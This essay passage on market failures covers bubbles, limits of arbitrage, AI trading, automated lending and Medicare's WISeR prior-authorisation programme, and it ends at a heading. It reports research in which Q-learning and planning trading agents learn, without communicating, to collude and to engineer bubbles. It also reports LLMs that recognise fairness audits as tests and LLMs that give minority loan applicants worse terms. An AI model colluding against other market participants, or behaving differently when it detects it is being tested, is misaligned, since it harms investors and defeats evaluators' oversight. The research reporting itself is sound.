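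For example, suppose a share has long been worth 100. On Monday a few speculators learn that it is now worth 110, and on Tuesday everyone else finds out. Trend-followers also buy on Tuesday, and their buying adds half of Monday's rise to the price:

Tuesday's price = 110 + ½ × (Monday's price − 100)

If the speculators do nothing, the price is 100 on Monday and rises to its correct level of 110 on Tuesday. If they buy until Monday's price reaches 110, Tuesday's price is 115, so anyone who bought at 110 makes 5. That profit attracts more buying on Monday until the price reaches 120.

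| Monday's price | Tuesday's price | Gain from buying on Monday and selling on Tuesday | Overpricing on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 110 | 10 | 0 |
| 110 | 115 | 5 | 5 |
| 116 | 118 | 2 | 8 |
| 120 | 120 | 0 | 10 |

The speculators were right about the share, but their trading raises Tuesday's price to 120, when it would otherwise have been 110, the correct price. It falls back to 110 once the trend-followers stop buying. People who bought at 120 lose 10 a share, and speculators who bought early on Monday or sold short on Tuesday gain at their expense.

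These speculators buy low and sell high, as in Friedman's account, but they widen the price swing because their own buying helps create the high price. Friedman might have replied that trend-followers who keep losing money eventually run out of it. Each of them may, but a widely reported boom attracts new ones.

### Betting against a bubble with clients' money

A trader could instead sell the overpriced share short and wait for the price to fall. Shleifer and Robert Vishny argued in *The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997) that this is difficult because most people who do it for a living are investing other people's money.

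Suppose a fund manager has $100 million from clients and sells short 500,000 shares at 100 each, because she has worked out that they are worth 50. If the price went straight to 50, the fund would make $25 million. Instead the price first climbs to 160, leaving the fund with a $30 million loss. Her clients see the loss but can't check her calculation, so many of them ask for their money back. To repay them, she has to close part of the bet just when it promises the most profit, and the shares she buys at 160 to do so push the price up further.

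A manager who foresees this will bet less. Arbitrage can therefore be weakest when prices are furthest from fundamental value, contrary to the textbook case. Better software might improve her estimate of 50, but errors in that estimate are not why she bets less.

### Waiting for others to sell

Even a fund with patient clients may prefer to wait before selling. In *Bubbles and Crashes* (2003), Dilip Abreu and Markus Brunnermeier supposed that professional investors realise at different times that a price is too high, and that none of them knows how many others have already noticed. No fund is large enough to burst the bubble alone. It bursts when enough of them sell at once, and until then each earns money by staying invested.

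If shares rise by 4% a month during a bubble and would lose 40% in a crash, holding them for another month is profitable on average as long as the chance of a crash in that month is below about 9%. Every fund can reason this way, so a bubble can last long after all of them know about it. Minor news may then cause a crash because everybody sees it at the same time and expects the others to sell.

Brunnermeier and Stefan Nagel looked for this behaviour in *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble* (2004), using the holdings that American fund managers had to report every quarter. Between 1998 and 2000, technology shares made up a larger part of hedge funds' portfolios than of the market as a whole. The funds did not push the prices of these shares down, and they cut their holdings of particular shares before those shares collapsed. Funds that hadn't noticed the bubble would be unlikely to get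 the timing right so often.

During the dot-com bubble, Julian Robertson's Tiger Management largely refused to buy technology shares, lost clients as a result, and announced its closure in March 2000, the month the Nasdaq peaked. Stanley Druckenmiller, who ran George Soros's Quantum Fund, bought technology shares but sold slightly too late. He said the fund had thought the bubble would last a little longer.

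Managers had to report the shares they owned but not their short positions, so the holdings data are incomplete. Brunnermeier and Nagel checked the funds' returns for signs of large hidden bets against technology stocks and found none.

### Programs that learn to hold back

The hedge funds of 1999 had human managers, who could have decided to act differently. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) examines what happens when the informed speculators are Q-learning agents, the trial-and-error programs from the previous section.

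The simulated market has a few speculators who know what an asset is worth, noise traders who buy and sell at random, and a large group of investors who respond to the price but not to information about value. A market maker sets the price after seeing the combined orders. Each program remembers only the previous period's value and price and cannot communicate with the others.

An informed speculator faces a trade-off in such a market, because buying an underpriced asset makes it more expensive. Suppose an asset is worth 10 more than its price, two speculators know this, and each unit they buy raises the price by 1. (These numbers are illustrative and simpler than the model.)

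| | Units bought by each | Gap left between price and value | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 3.33 | 3.33 | 11.1 |
| Both hold back | 2.5 | 5 | 12.5 |

Both speculators earn more by holding back, and the price stays further from value. But if one secretly buys 3.75 units while the other buys 2.5, the cheat earns 14.1. People in this position usually need some kind of agreement to resist the temptation to cheat.

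The trading programs learned to hold back without an agreement. When there was little random trading and the price was not tightly tied to value, they settled on what economists call a price-trigger strategy. If the price moved further than it would have with every program holding back, they all traded aggressively for a while, which cost all of them money, including the one that had cheated. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial intelligence" and prove that fully rational traders could sustain it too.

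A trigger can't work when there is so much random trading that nobody can identify a cheat's order. The programs earned excess profits anyway, through what the three researchers call "artificial stupidity". Aggressive strategies have more variable results, so a program that tries one is likely to suffer a large loss eventually and drop it for good, just as the Q-learning investors withdrew from a healthy fund. A strategy with lucky results stays in use until its average result becomes clear. The programs gradually discard the aggressive strategies and keep the cautious ones, which here raises all their profits.

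In both cases the market became less liquid, so an order of a given size moved the price more, and prices reflected less of the speculators' information. These effects are not bubbles, since the price can be too low as easily as too high. But they bear directly on the optimistic argument, because the programs have the exact correct value and trade for profit, yet close less of the gap between price and value than competing traders would.

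Smarter software might at least cure the stupidity, but Dou and colleagues doubt that firms would install it. If one firm upgraded, it would take profits from its rivals, they would upgrade too, and all of them would end up earning very little. The firms therefore do better by keeping basic programs. This seems to me the weakest step in the paper, because by the same reasoning no cartel member would ever cheat. A fund that expected to stay a year ahead of its rivals would have a strong reason to upgrade.

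The three researchers present the study as a qualitative proof of concept. All their programs run the same algorithm with the same settings, which makes collusion easier but, they say, isn't strictly necessary for it.

### Programs that plan a bubble

A Q-learning agent of this kind reacts to the latest price. A planning program also accounts for how its trades today will change the market later, as buying ahead of the crowd requires. Dou (2026) presented further work with Goldstein and Ji on traders that can plan this way in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*.

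The model assumes three groups of traders. Trend-followers buy what has risen and sell what has fallen. Arbitrageurs trade against mispricing but are limited in how much they can trade, like the manager whose clients left. A few large speculators know the asset's value and might work together, buying heavily to start a bubble and later selling to the trend-followers. They can also sell together to push the price below value and then buy back cheaply, which Dou calls a negative bubble.

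This is harder to organise than an ordinary cartel. Once the price is far above value, each speculator wants to sell before the others do, so nobody wants to keep to a plan to sell together. The threat of punishment is also weak, because if a speculator fails to join in the early buying, no large bubble forms and the others have little profit to deny that speculator. Both obstacles resemble the problem in Abreu and Brunnermeier's model, where nobody can be sure when the others will sell.

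In the simulations, programs with a planning module overcame these obstacles by trial and error, using what Dou calls compounded price-trigger rules. A single trigger makes a program trade aggressively when the price strays from the level that restrained trading would produce. Compounding the triggers would make a program's trading at each stage of the bubble depend on prices at earlier stages, so that selling too soon or buying too little would change how the others traded afterwards. Where trend-following was strong, the programs converged, without communicating, on creating bubbles and profiting from them, and the market became much more fragile.

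In slides for the ECB's 2026 forum in Sintra, Goldstein summarised both papers and explained that they rely on simulations because markets with several learning programs are too complicated for conventional theory, and researchers lack the data to study them in real markets. He also argued that experiments on algorithms carry over to the real world better than experiments on people do. This is plausible for the algorithms themselves, since a firm could install the same code, but less convincing for the market around them, which the researchers designed to contain trend-followers and limited arbitrage. The papers show that software can learn to create a bubble under suitable conditions, but not how often those conditions occur in real markets. Goldstein also wrote that, in early theoretical work, human traders may still have the advantage over AI in many cases.

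### Crowded trades

Funds can destabilise a market without planning to if their models lead them to the same trades. When one has to sell, the price falls for the others, and some of them then have to sell too.

The best-documented case, from August 2007, predates today's AI. Several funds that picked shares with statistical models lost large sums within days, although the market as a whole had no comparable loss. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo, in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (2007), could not see the funds' holdings, so they built a simple strategy of the same type and ran it on the actual prices. It lost almost 7% in three days and regained most of that on the fourth. They inferred that at least one large fund had sold in a hurry and pushed prices against others with similar positions. A loss caused by bad news about the companies would probably not have reversed so fast.

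A more recent example comes from government bonds. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) describes a small number of heavily indebted hedge funds that follow similar strategies in several countries. After the war between Israel, the United States and Iran began, some of them closed positions they had in common. Hedge funds' net borrowing against UK government bonds fell by £19 billion, or 21%. The market kept functioning, but the selling amplified some of the rise in bond yields.

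Neither case shows that funds using the same language model hold the same positions. In 2007 the common factor was a family of statistical methods, and in 2026 it was a strategy that people can copy without any AI. The concern about AI is an extrapolation from these cases, but a reasonable one, because many firms would rent models from the same few suppliers.

The committee said in March that financial firms had not yet adopted generative or agentic AI in a way that would present a risk to the whole system. It expected the risk to grow, perhaps rapidly, as firms used these tools more. In April, Insurance Journal (2026) reported that the Bank was testing whether AI agents might herd and so deepen a sell-off. In June, Sarah Breeden, the deputy governor responsible for financial stability, said in *Agents of change* (2026) that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such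 as research, but that this could change quickly. She proposed studying measures such as automatic trading halts and building public policy goals into the agents' objectives.

That last idea amounts to adding E, the effect on everyone else, to what the program maximises. A firm whose agent gave up profit to keep the market stable would fall behind firms whose agents did not, so the idea would probably require a rule that applied to all firms.

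### Would faster software make prices more accurate?

Supporters of AI trading can reply that its main benefit is that prices should reflect the facts sooner, because software reads company accounts, shipping records and news faster than any analyst. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* warns about correlated positions but accepts that wider use of AI in trading could make markets more efficient.

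An earlier generation of automated traders provides some evidence for this. In *High-Frequency Trading and Price Discovery* (2014), Jonathan Brogaard, Terrence Hendershott and Ryan Riordan found that high-frequency traders on the Nasdaq tended to trade in the direction of lasting price changes and against temporary pricing errors. But the errors they corrected lasted for seconds, and a bubble can last for years.

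How much AI would help with bubbles depends on which obstacle keeps the price wrong. In the Monday and Tuesday example, trend-followers caused the overpricing. If AI advice persuaded most of them to look at value instead, so that their buying raised the price by only a tenth of Monday's rise, the speculators would stop at about 111 rather than 120. If the new software followed trends, as several language models did in the laboratory, the overpricing would grow.

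Faster analysis should also shorten the wait in Abreu and Brunnermeier's model, because funds would discover the bubble at nearly the same time and have less reason to think they were early. The crash would come sooner and from a lower price, which is a gain, though everyone would be selling at once. For the manager with nervous clients, faster analysis does little unless it also convinces the clients. The programs that learned to hold back already had the exact value, so more information could not have helped them.

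### The AI investment boom

The boom in AI companies' shares is a chance to observe these mechanisms. It tests whether a market full of capable, well-paid speculators keeps prices near fundamental value, although the result is hard to judge because, as in past booms, nobody can measure that value. It doesn't test AI traders, since firms were doing little autonomous trading by mid-2026.

Caballero (2026), in *Speculative-Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, argues that high valuations can be both justified and fragile. Whether a valuation is justified depends on the return that investors require. A data centre that earns $6 million a year forever is worth $100 million to investors who require 6%, and $150 million to investors who require 4%. A price of $150 million is therefore too high in an economy where investors require 6%, but Caballero argues that high prices can help bring about an economy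 in which they are correct.

Normally, each additional machine earns less than the one before, because the number of workers who can use it is limited. AI can do workers' tasks, so investment in AI also adds to the supply of labour, and for a while the return on further investment stops falling. Meanwhile, a larger share of income goes to the owners of capital. In the model, they save a larger share of their wealth as they get richer, which lowers the return they require. High share prices encourage firms to invest, this investment makes the owners richer, and their saving supports the high prices.

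The same economy can also settle at a low level of investment, with little AI and a high required return. Investors can lose confidence partway through the boom even if nothing about AI has changed. Prices then fall and firms stop building. The wealth that would have lowered the required return never appears, so the pessimists turn out to be right.

A successful boom may not benefit everyone. In Caballero's model, workers receive a share of output equal to (1 − α) / N, where α is a constant and N is the total supply of labour, counting human workers as 1. If AI supplied as much labour as people do, N would be 2 and the workers' share would halve. Wages in the model stagnate until firms have deployed AI, then rise again.

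Caballero calls this a possibility argument and does not claim that current valuations fully fit it. The argument also works only if the cost of expanding quickly is moderate. If building is very cheap, supply catches up before prices can rise much, and if it is very expensive, only implausibly high prices would sustain the boom.

High prices can also be defended without assuming coordinated optimism. Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi asked in *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?* (2006) whether uncertainty alone could explain the dot-com prices. Suppose investors require a return of 10% a year and a firm will pay a dividend of 1 next year. If the dividend then grows by 5% a year forever, the share is worth 20. If the growth rate is equally likely to be 2% or 8%, the share is worth either 12.5 or 50, an average of about 31. The uncertainty adds more than half to the price, with expected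 growth still at 5%. If growth turns out to be 2%, the price collapses, even though investors had valued the share reasonably. The same arithmetic could apply to AI firms, and it makes a crash poor evidence of a bubble.

Sceptics point to how companies are paying for the boom. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, describes the financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank expected the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds during the year, more than double the previous year's total and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. These cloud companies can't simply wait for the revenue to arrive, because their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments together exceed $4 trillion,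 according to a Bank estimate reported in World Journal's *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫*.

*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) is more cautious. It notes that, unlike in housing bubbles, households have not borrowed heavily to take part, but that the boom is concentrated in a few firms with enormous capital needs. It recommends assessing a bubble using several kinds of evidence together, including what investors expect, what stops them from trading on their views, and where the capital goes.

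Share prices fell sharply in the autumn. The Nasdaq-100, which is dominated by technology companies, reached a record on 6 October and was briefly about 20% lower on 25 November. At the end of the month, The Business Times' *Nasdaq-100 slides into correction as AI doubts and inflation collide* (2026) put it about 17% below the record. CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026) reported that the main index of chip companies' shares had lost more than 43% since June. Anthropic, which had listed its shares at $83 a week earlier, traded below $74. The yield on one set of bonds from CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing capacity, rose to almost 18%, a sign that investors doubted they would be repaid in full.

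Investors gave several explanations for the falls. Derek Halpenny of the bank MUFG said higher interest rates were undermining confidence in the financing of AI expansion, according to The Irish Times' *US stocks sell-off deepens as AI trade cracks* (2026). Others blamed inflation, new tariffs, and midterm election results that made tighter regulation more likely. The Business Times' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* reported that even after the falls, the Bank thought valuations looked "stretched" on some measures.

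The Bank also found that some hedge funds had amplified the swings by reducing their borrowing, though the effects on other markets were limited. This is the same problem that the fund manager with nervous clients faces, but in the other direction. A fund that has borrowed to buy shares must sell when their price falls, whatever it thinks they are worth, so the price can drop below fundamental value as easily as it rose above it.

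It is too early to tell whether the autumn's fall was a correction, but a fund that sold AI shares short in October made the same profit either way. If the sceptics are right, the fund helped keep savings out of data centres that would never have paid for themselves. If Caballero's mechanism was at work, it may have helped stop investment that would have justified October's prices.

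## Automated lending and discrimination

Lending seems to offer an easier way to profit from other people's mistakes than short selling, where a fund may lose its clients before an overpriced share falls. A lender who finds good borrowers that others refuse can make the loans, wait, and keep the interest. If prejudice leads some lenders to turn these people away, profit-seeking software ought to correct the misallocation.

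### Becker's argument

In *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957), Gary Becker treated prejudice as a taste that people pay to indulge. An employer who dislikes a group of workers passes over some who would have earned him money, and a competitor without that taste hires them and makes more.

The same applies to loans. Suppose 1,000 people in a town each want to borrow $10,000 for a year, and 200 of them belong to a minority. Each borrower must repay $11,000 and has a 5% chance of defaulting and repaying nothing, so the average loan brings back $10,450 and earns $450. Two lenders share the majority's business equally, but only one lends to the minority. Each lender spends $150,000 a year on staff and offices.

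| Lender | Loans | Profit when a loan earns $450 | Profit when a loan earns $300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses the minority | 400 | $30,000 | −$30,000 |
| Lends to everyone | 600 | $120,000 | $30,000 |

The second lender can afford to cut its interest rate until each loan earns only $300. The first lender has to match the cut to keep its customers, but then it makes a loss. Its owner can carry on only if he covers the cost of his prejudice with his own money.

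A rich owner might give up profit to discriminate for decades. Competition can correct this only if at least one lender doesn't share the prejudice and has enough money to serve the people whom others refuse. Becker knew that customers could be prejudiced too. If the majority's borrowers avoid any bank that serves the minority, turning the minority away may be the more profitable policy, even in a competitive market.

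### When discrimination pays

A lender can also discriminate without disliking anybody. In the theory of statistical discrimination, which Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow developed in the early 1970s, a lender who can't tell how risky an applicant is uses race or sex as a clue.

Suppose the minority's average default rate is 10%, perhaps because past exclusion left its members with fewer savings. A $10,000 loan now returns $9,900 on average, a loss of $100. A lender who knows nothing else about these applicants makes the most money by refusing them all, even though nine in ten would have repaid.

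Better software could help some of the minority applicants whom lenders refuse. If half the minority has a 4% risk of default and the other half 16%, a loan to someone in the safer half earns $560 on average, while a loan to someone in the riskier half loses $760. A lender whose software can tell them apart will lend to the safer half, so in this case seeking profit leads to fairer treatment. If no affordable data separates the two halves, lenders will keep refusing both.

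These refusals can also be self-fulfilling. People who expect a bank to refuse them regardless of their credit record have less reason to build a good one, so the group's average risk stays high. Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury showed in 1993 how employers' beliefs about two equally able groups of workers could be self-fulfilling in the same way. Each employer or lender bears only a small part of the resulting harm, most of which falls on future applicants.

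### Small banks that automated

Studying loans that carry no risk for the lender helps separate prejudice from statistical discrimination. *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (Howell, Kuchler and colleagues, 2024) examines millions of such loans from the Paycheck Protection Program, which supported small American firms during the pandemic. Private lenders chose which firms to serve and earned a 5% fee on loans of up to $350,000. The government guaranteed every loan in full, fixed the interest rate and tied the loan's size to the firm's payroll, so lenders had no reason to use race to predict default.

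The researchers estimated owners' race for about 4.2 million loans, mainly from names and locations. Black-owned firms received 3.3% of small banks' loans, 6.2% of the four largest banks' loans, and 26.5% of loans from fintech lenders, which take applications online and process them with software.

Fintech lenders differ from banks in many other ways, so Howell and colleagues also studied 20 small and medium-sized banks that automated their processing partway through the program. Black-owned firms received 4.4% of these banks' loans before the change and 12% after it. Some of that rise might have happened anyway, because Black-owned firms' share of loans was growing across the whole program. But the rise was 6 percentage points larger than at 3,941 similar banks that did not automate, and the two groups' trends had not differed beforehand. When the researchers compared firms of the same kind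 that received loans of the same size, the difference was 4.3 points, still enough to nearly double the original share.

Part of the explanation is that banks earned smaller fees on smaller loans. The fee would be about $1,216 on the average loan to a Black-owned firm ($24,315) and about $5,516 on the average loan to a White-owned firm ($110,317). A bank with too few staff to process every application had a reason to process the large ones first, even if nobody there was prejudiced. Software made the small loans worth processing, which is consistent with the optimistic argument that automation makes it worthwhile to pursue opportunities too small to justify a person's time.

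Prejudice seems to explain some of the rest. Automation raised lending to Black-owned firms more in places with greater hostility towards Black people, which the researchers measured in six ways, including racist internet searches and housing segregation. They also studied about 280,000 applications that an online marketplace had sent to lenders almost at random. Black-owned firms were 3.9 percentage points less likely than otherwise similar firms to get a loan from a conventional lender, but there was no gap at fintech lenders.

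Banks that discriminated had not lost out to competitors, probably because prejudice cost them so little. Some banks received at least 100 times their normal number of applications. A bank with a long queue loses nothing by turning one firm away when an equally good one is waiting. Software shortened the queue and took the decision away from staff who might have been prejudiced.

The before-and-after comparison uses 20 banks that chose to automate. One of the researchers works for Ocrolus, a company that analyses documents for lenders and supplied some of the data. A more important limit is that the software only had to check paperwork, while in ordinary lending it also has to predict who will repay.

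### The price of a mortgage

Researchers can account for the risk of default when they compare interest rates on many American mortgages. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies, guarantee these loans and charge lenders for that risk according to a published schedule. If two borrowers in the same risk class pay different rates, the risk of default should not be the reason.

*Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) found that Black and Latino borrowers paid more than other borrowers of equal risk, which cost them over $450 million a year. The gap was similar at fintech and other lenders on mortgages backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, but smaller at fintech lenders on some mortgages insured by the Federal Housing Administration. An earlier draft put the gap on home-purchase loans at 0.079 percentage points, or about $237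 a year on a $300,000 loan.

In a 2019 draft, Bartlett and colleagues estimated that discrimination led lenders to reject between 740,000 and 1.3 million minority applications from 2009 to 2015, but they found no discrimination in fintech lenders' approvals. A profit-seeking lender would behave in much this way, because it earns nothing by refusing a safe borrower but can earn extra by charging her more if she doesn't compare offers or has few other lenders nearby. If minority borrowers compare fewer offers, software that sets prices to maximise profit could learn to charge them more without any information about race.

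The number of discriminatory refusals is less certain than the price gap. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending* attributes most of the difference in refusals between minority and White applicants to observable risks, such as lower credit scores and larger debts. Risks that the researchers could not observe directly explain at least some of the remaining gap of 1 to 2 percentage points. Race-blind government software also approved minority applicants less often, so taking the loan officer out of the decision would leave much of the difference in place.

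### Who gains from a better model

*Predictably Unequal* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) compared traditional and machine-learning models for predicting default on American mortgages. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from a switch to the more accurate machine-learning models. In a simulated credit market, the switch widened differences in interest rates both between groups and within them.

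A more accurate lending model can benefit a smaller share of minority borrowers than of other borrowers. Suppose the true default rates are 12% for people with low incomes, 4% for middle incomes and 2% for high incomes. If the three groups are the same size, the best-fitting straight line predicts 11%, 6% and 1%. A flexible model that predicts all three rates correctly raises the predicted risk of low-income borrowers and lowers that of middle-income borrowers. If a larger share of the minority has low incomes and a smaller share has middle incomes, a smaller share of its members gains.

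A flexible model might also infer an applicant's race from permitted information, such as income and location. Fuster and colleagues attribute most of the change to the model's better fit. Total social value could still rise in this case, because more of the money would go to people who repay it. By Becker's argument, lenders would stop refusing profitable loans, but the gap between groups could still widen.

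Becker also proposed a test for bias based on profit. If a lender prices risk correctly, loans to every group should earn about the same return. If loans to one group earn more, its members are paying too much for their risk. Default rates are a poorer test because they can differ between groups even when a lender treats all applicants alike. If a lender accepts everyone with a default risk below 10%, a group whose members cluster around 9% will default more often than one whose members cluster around 2%.

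In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) applied the profit test to 79,251 loans from 2019 that a US online platform approved and priced without human involvement. Loans to women returned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7%, while those to White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers returned between 8.3% and 8.8%. By this test, the platform overcharged women and undercharged Black borrowers. The lender aimed for higher returns on riskier loans, and its targets for men and Black borrowers were among the highest, which makes their lower returns more striking.

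The platform withheld its risk scores, so the researchers trained their own model on the same information, which by law excluded race and sex. Their model overestimated women's risk and underestimated Black borrowers' risk. Adding race and sex corrected both errors. A lender free to use such a model could win business from women by charging them less, and it would charge Black borrowers more. The ban therefore keeps women's prices too high while protecting Black borrowers from higher prices.

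### Borrowers whom nobody has tested

Coots and colleagues could measure returns only on loans that the platform had made. Lenders face the same limit, because they never learn whether the people they rejected would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Because of it, a lender can keep refusing good borrowers without seeing evidence of its mistake.

Suppose a lender has little experience with recent immigrants and thinks their default rate is equally likely to be 5% or 15%. On the $10,000 loan from the earlier example, it would expect to earn $450 at the lower rate and lose $650 at the higher one, so its overall expected loss is $100. A lender that judges each loan separately refuses them all. If the true rate is 5%, it never finds out and keeps missing a profitable market, much as the Q-learning investors who left a healthy fund never learned that staying was profitable.

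The lender could find out by making 200 test loans, at an expected cost of $20,000. About 10 defaults would suggest a default rate of 5%, and about 30 would suggest 15%. If 1,000 such people apply every year and the rate is 5%, lending to them earns $450,000 a year. An even chance of earning that much makes the test well worth its cost. But rivals who notice the lender's success can copy it without paying for a test, and a manager whose bonus depends on this year's losses may not want to run one.

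*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) shows how much difference such tests can make. The study used past applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. A standard algorithm estimated each applicant's chance of being hired if interviewed, and chose those with the highest chances. A second algorithm gave extra credit to applicants whose chances were more uncertain. Offered one applicant with a 30% chance, give or take 3 points, and another with a 25% chance, give or take 20, it would pick the second, whose chance might be as high as 45%. Both algorithms learned from the results of their choices, but only the second chose applicants partly to learn from them.

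| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Share of interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Standard algorithm | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring algorithm | 24.3% | 27% |

The standard algorithm was much better than the recruiters at finding people the company would hire, but it interviewed fewer than half as many Black and Hispanic applicants as they did. The exploring algorithm interviewed more than twice as many as the recruiters, and its success rate was nearly three times theirs. It had no instruction to increase diversity. A version without information on race, ethnicity or sex also selected more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters did.

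The hiring rates for the algorithms are estimates, because the company had not interviewed everyone the algorithms chose. Li and colleagues inferred the missing results from interviewed applicants with similar résumés. These estimates would mislead if recruiters had noticed something useful that the data left out. But the company had assigned résumés to recruiters at random, and applicants selected by strict recruiters did no better than those selected by lenient ones. The study also measured success by the company's own hiring decisions, which may be biased, and the researchers had job performance data for only a small number of people.

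With exploration, the company made 5 fewer hires per 100 interviews than with the standard algorithm. A lender would usually lose more by exploring, because a failed interview wastes about an hour, while a failed $10,000 loan can lose the full amount. It could limit its losses by starting untested borrowers on small loans. Even so, a firm that wants the best results this quarter will prefer the standard algorithm.

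### Language models as loan officers

An LLM can read an entire loan application, including the applicant's name and address. Researchers test for discrimination by giving a model applications that differ only in a detail that suggests the applicant's race. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) found that several open-source models were less likely to approve minority applicants or offered them worse terms, and that the gaps were larger than those in historical lending data. The paper acknowledges that lenders do not normally let an LLM make these decisions directly.

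A model that approves two groups at equal rates may still favour approval more strongly for one of them. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) tests for this by making a model answer either "approve" or "deny" and measuring how strongly it favoured that answer for Black and White applicants with similar credit scores. If the model approved both applicants but came much closer to refusing one, a small change to the application could produce unequal decisions.

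The newest models do better in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026). Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, using names to signal race and sex. The models rated applicants, accepted or rejected them, and ranked them in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between White applicants and other groups showed a statistically reliable difference, but the ranking test for lending was too weak to rule out a small penalty of up to 0.132 places.

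When four applications differed only in the applicant's name, the models always ranked them equally. When asked in an open question what the request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore based their ranking results on groups in which the applicants also differed in quality. The models described only 2% of these as fairness tests, so the lack of a clear racial gap there is better evidence than the equal ranking of identical applications. Being listed first raised an applicant's rank by about 0.11 places, at least as much as any racial difference in the rankings.

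These audits cover general-purpose models that were not trained to make money from loans. Training a model for that purpose on a bank's repayment records would reward statistical discrimination, and the model could use names and addresses to infer applicants' group membership. The records would also exclude everyone the bank had refused.

### Which discrimination survives competition

Profit-seeking tends to remove discrimination that loses money, including refusing borrowers out of dislike and refusing small loans that were once too expensive to process. The Paycheck Protection Program is good evidence that it removes both kinds, although banks needed new software as well as competition to change their behaviour.

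Profit-seeking automated lending leaves profitable discrimination in place. A lender gains by refusing people from a high-risk group when it can't tell the safe borrowers from the risky ones, and by charging more to people who don't compare offers. Better prediction helps some of the safe borrowers, but it also lets the lender identify more precisely whom it can overcharge. Ending these practices requires either a law that makes them unprofitable or more lenders for borrowers to choose from.

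Lending to an untested group of borrowers might be profitable, but the lender that finds out bears the cost, while its rivals share the benefit. A government could guarantee the first few hundred loans to such a group if the lender agrees to publish how many people repaid.

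## AI vendors paid to cut waste in Medicare

When nobody can earn money by correcting a failure, a government can pay someone to correct it. The US government is trying this in Medicare, its health insurance for people aged 65 and over and for some younger people with disabilities. Six technology companies now use AI to help review doctors' requests for certain treatments, and they earn a share of what Medicare saves when they refuse one.

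Traditional Medicare pays doctors for each service, so a doctor earns the same fee for a useless injection as for one that relieves pain. Private insurers limit such waste by making doctors ask permission first, a practice called prior authorisation. Traditional Medicare has rarely done so, KFF notes in *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026). It relies on regional contractors to check claims. The contractors review only a small percentage before paying, according to GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's auditor.

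### How the programme works

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, calls the programme WISeR, short for Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction. According to CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), the programme runs from 1 January 2026 to 31 December 2031. It covers Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, with one company for each state. The 13 services in the first year include steroid injections for back pain, electrical nerve stimulators, knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis and, in some regions, skin substitutes for wounds that won't heal. Emergency care is exempt.

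A doctor can ask the vendor for approval before treating a patient, and should normally get an answer within three days, or two in urgent cases. A doctor who treats first has to send the patient's records to the vendor before Medicare will pay. Either way, the vendor applies Medicare's existing coverage rules, and a clinician must review the case before the vendor refuses it.

After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request any number of times and ask to discuss it with a clinician who knows the specialty, but the same vendor judges each resubmission. To take the case to anyone else, the doctor has to give the treatment anyway, bill Medicare, and appeal after Medicare rejects the claim.

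It is unclear how much the AI contributes. An anonymous engineer interviewed for Think Global Health's *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans* said that the software performs much like the text-analysis programs insurers have used for decades, and that CMS employees make the final decisions. The CMS guide, however, assigns those decisions to the vendors. If the engineer is right, the vendors' incentives matter less than critics fear.

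### What a refusal earns

For each refusal that stands, CMS pays the vendor

payment = regional benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The benchmark is what Medicare spends on average when a patient in the area has the treatment. The discount is the share of claims for that treatment that the state's regular contractor rejected as medically unnecessary in 2025. It ensures that the vendor isn't paid for savings Medicare was already making. If the benchmark is $5,000 and the discount is 4%, a vendor with a good quality score earns $1,200.

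The quality multiplier depends on measures such as accuracy and speed. A vendor that scores at least 85% of the available points keeps its full payment, one that scores between 60% and 84% keeps 95%, and one that scores lower keeps 90%. Even a vendor in the lowest band would earn $1,080 for the same refusal. CMS can also withhold payments or remove a vendor from the programme, which would cost the vendor far more.

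Vendors earn nothing for approving a treatment. For refusals, they receive one payment per patient for a given treatment, and they bear the cost of reviewing every resubmission. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* argues that this gives them a reason to decide correctly the first time. That is true when the doctor resubmits, because a mistaken refusal then brings the vendor extra work and no money, but if the doctor gives up, the vendor keeps the full payment.

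Since July 2026, vendors have had to exempt doctors from requesting approval if they have submitted at least ten requests and had at least 90% of them approved. A doctor with one refusal in ten requests qualifies, but a second refusal would keep that doctor under review and preserve the vendor's chance of further payments.

### Two patients and one payment

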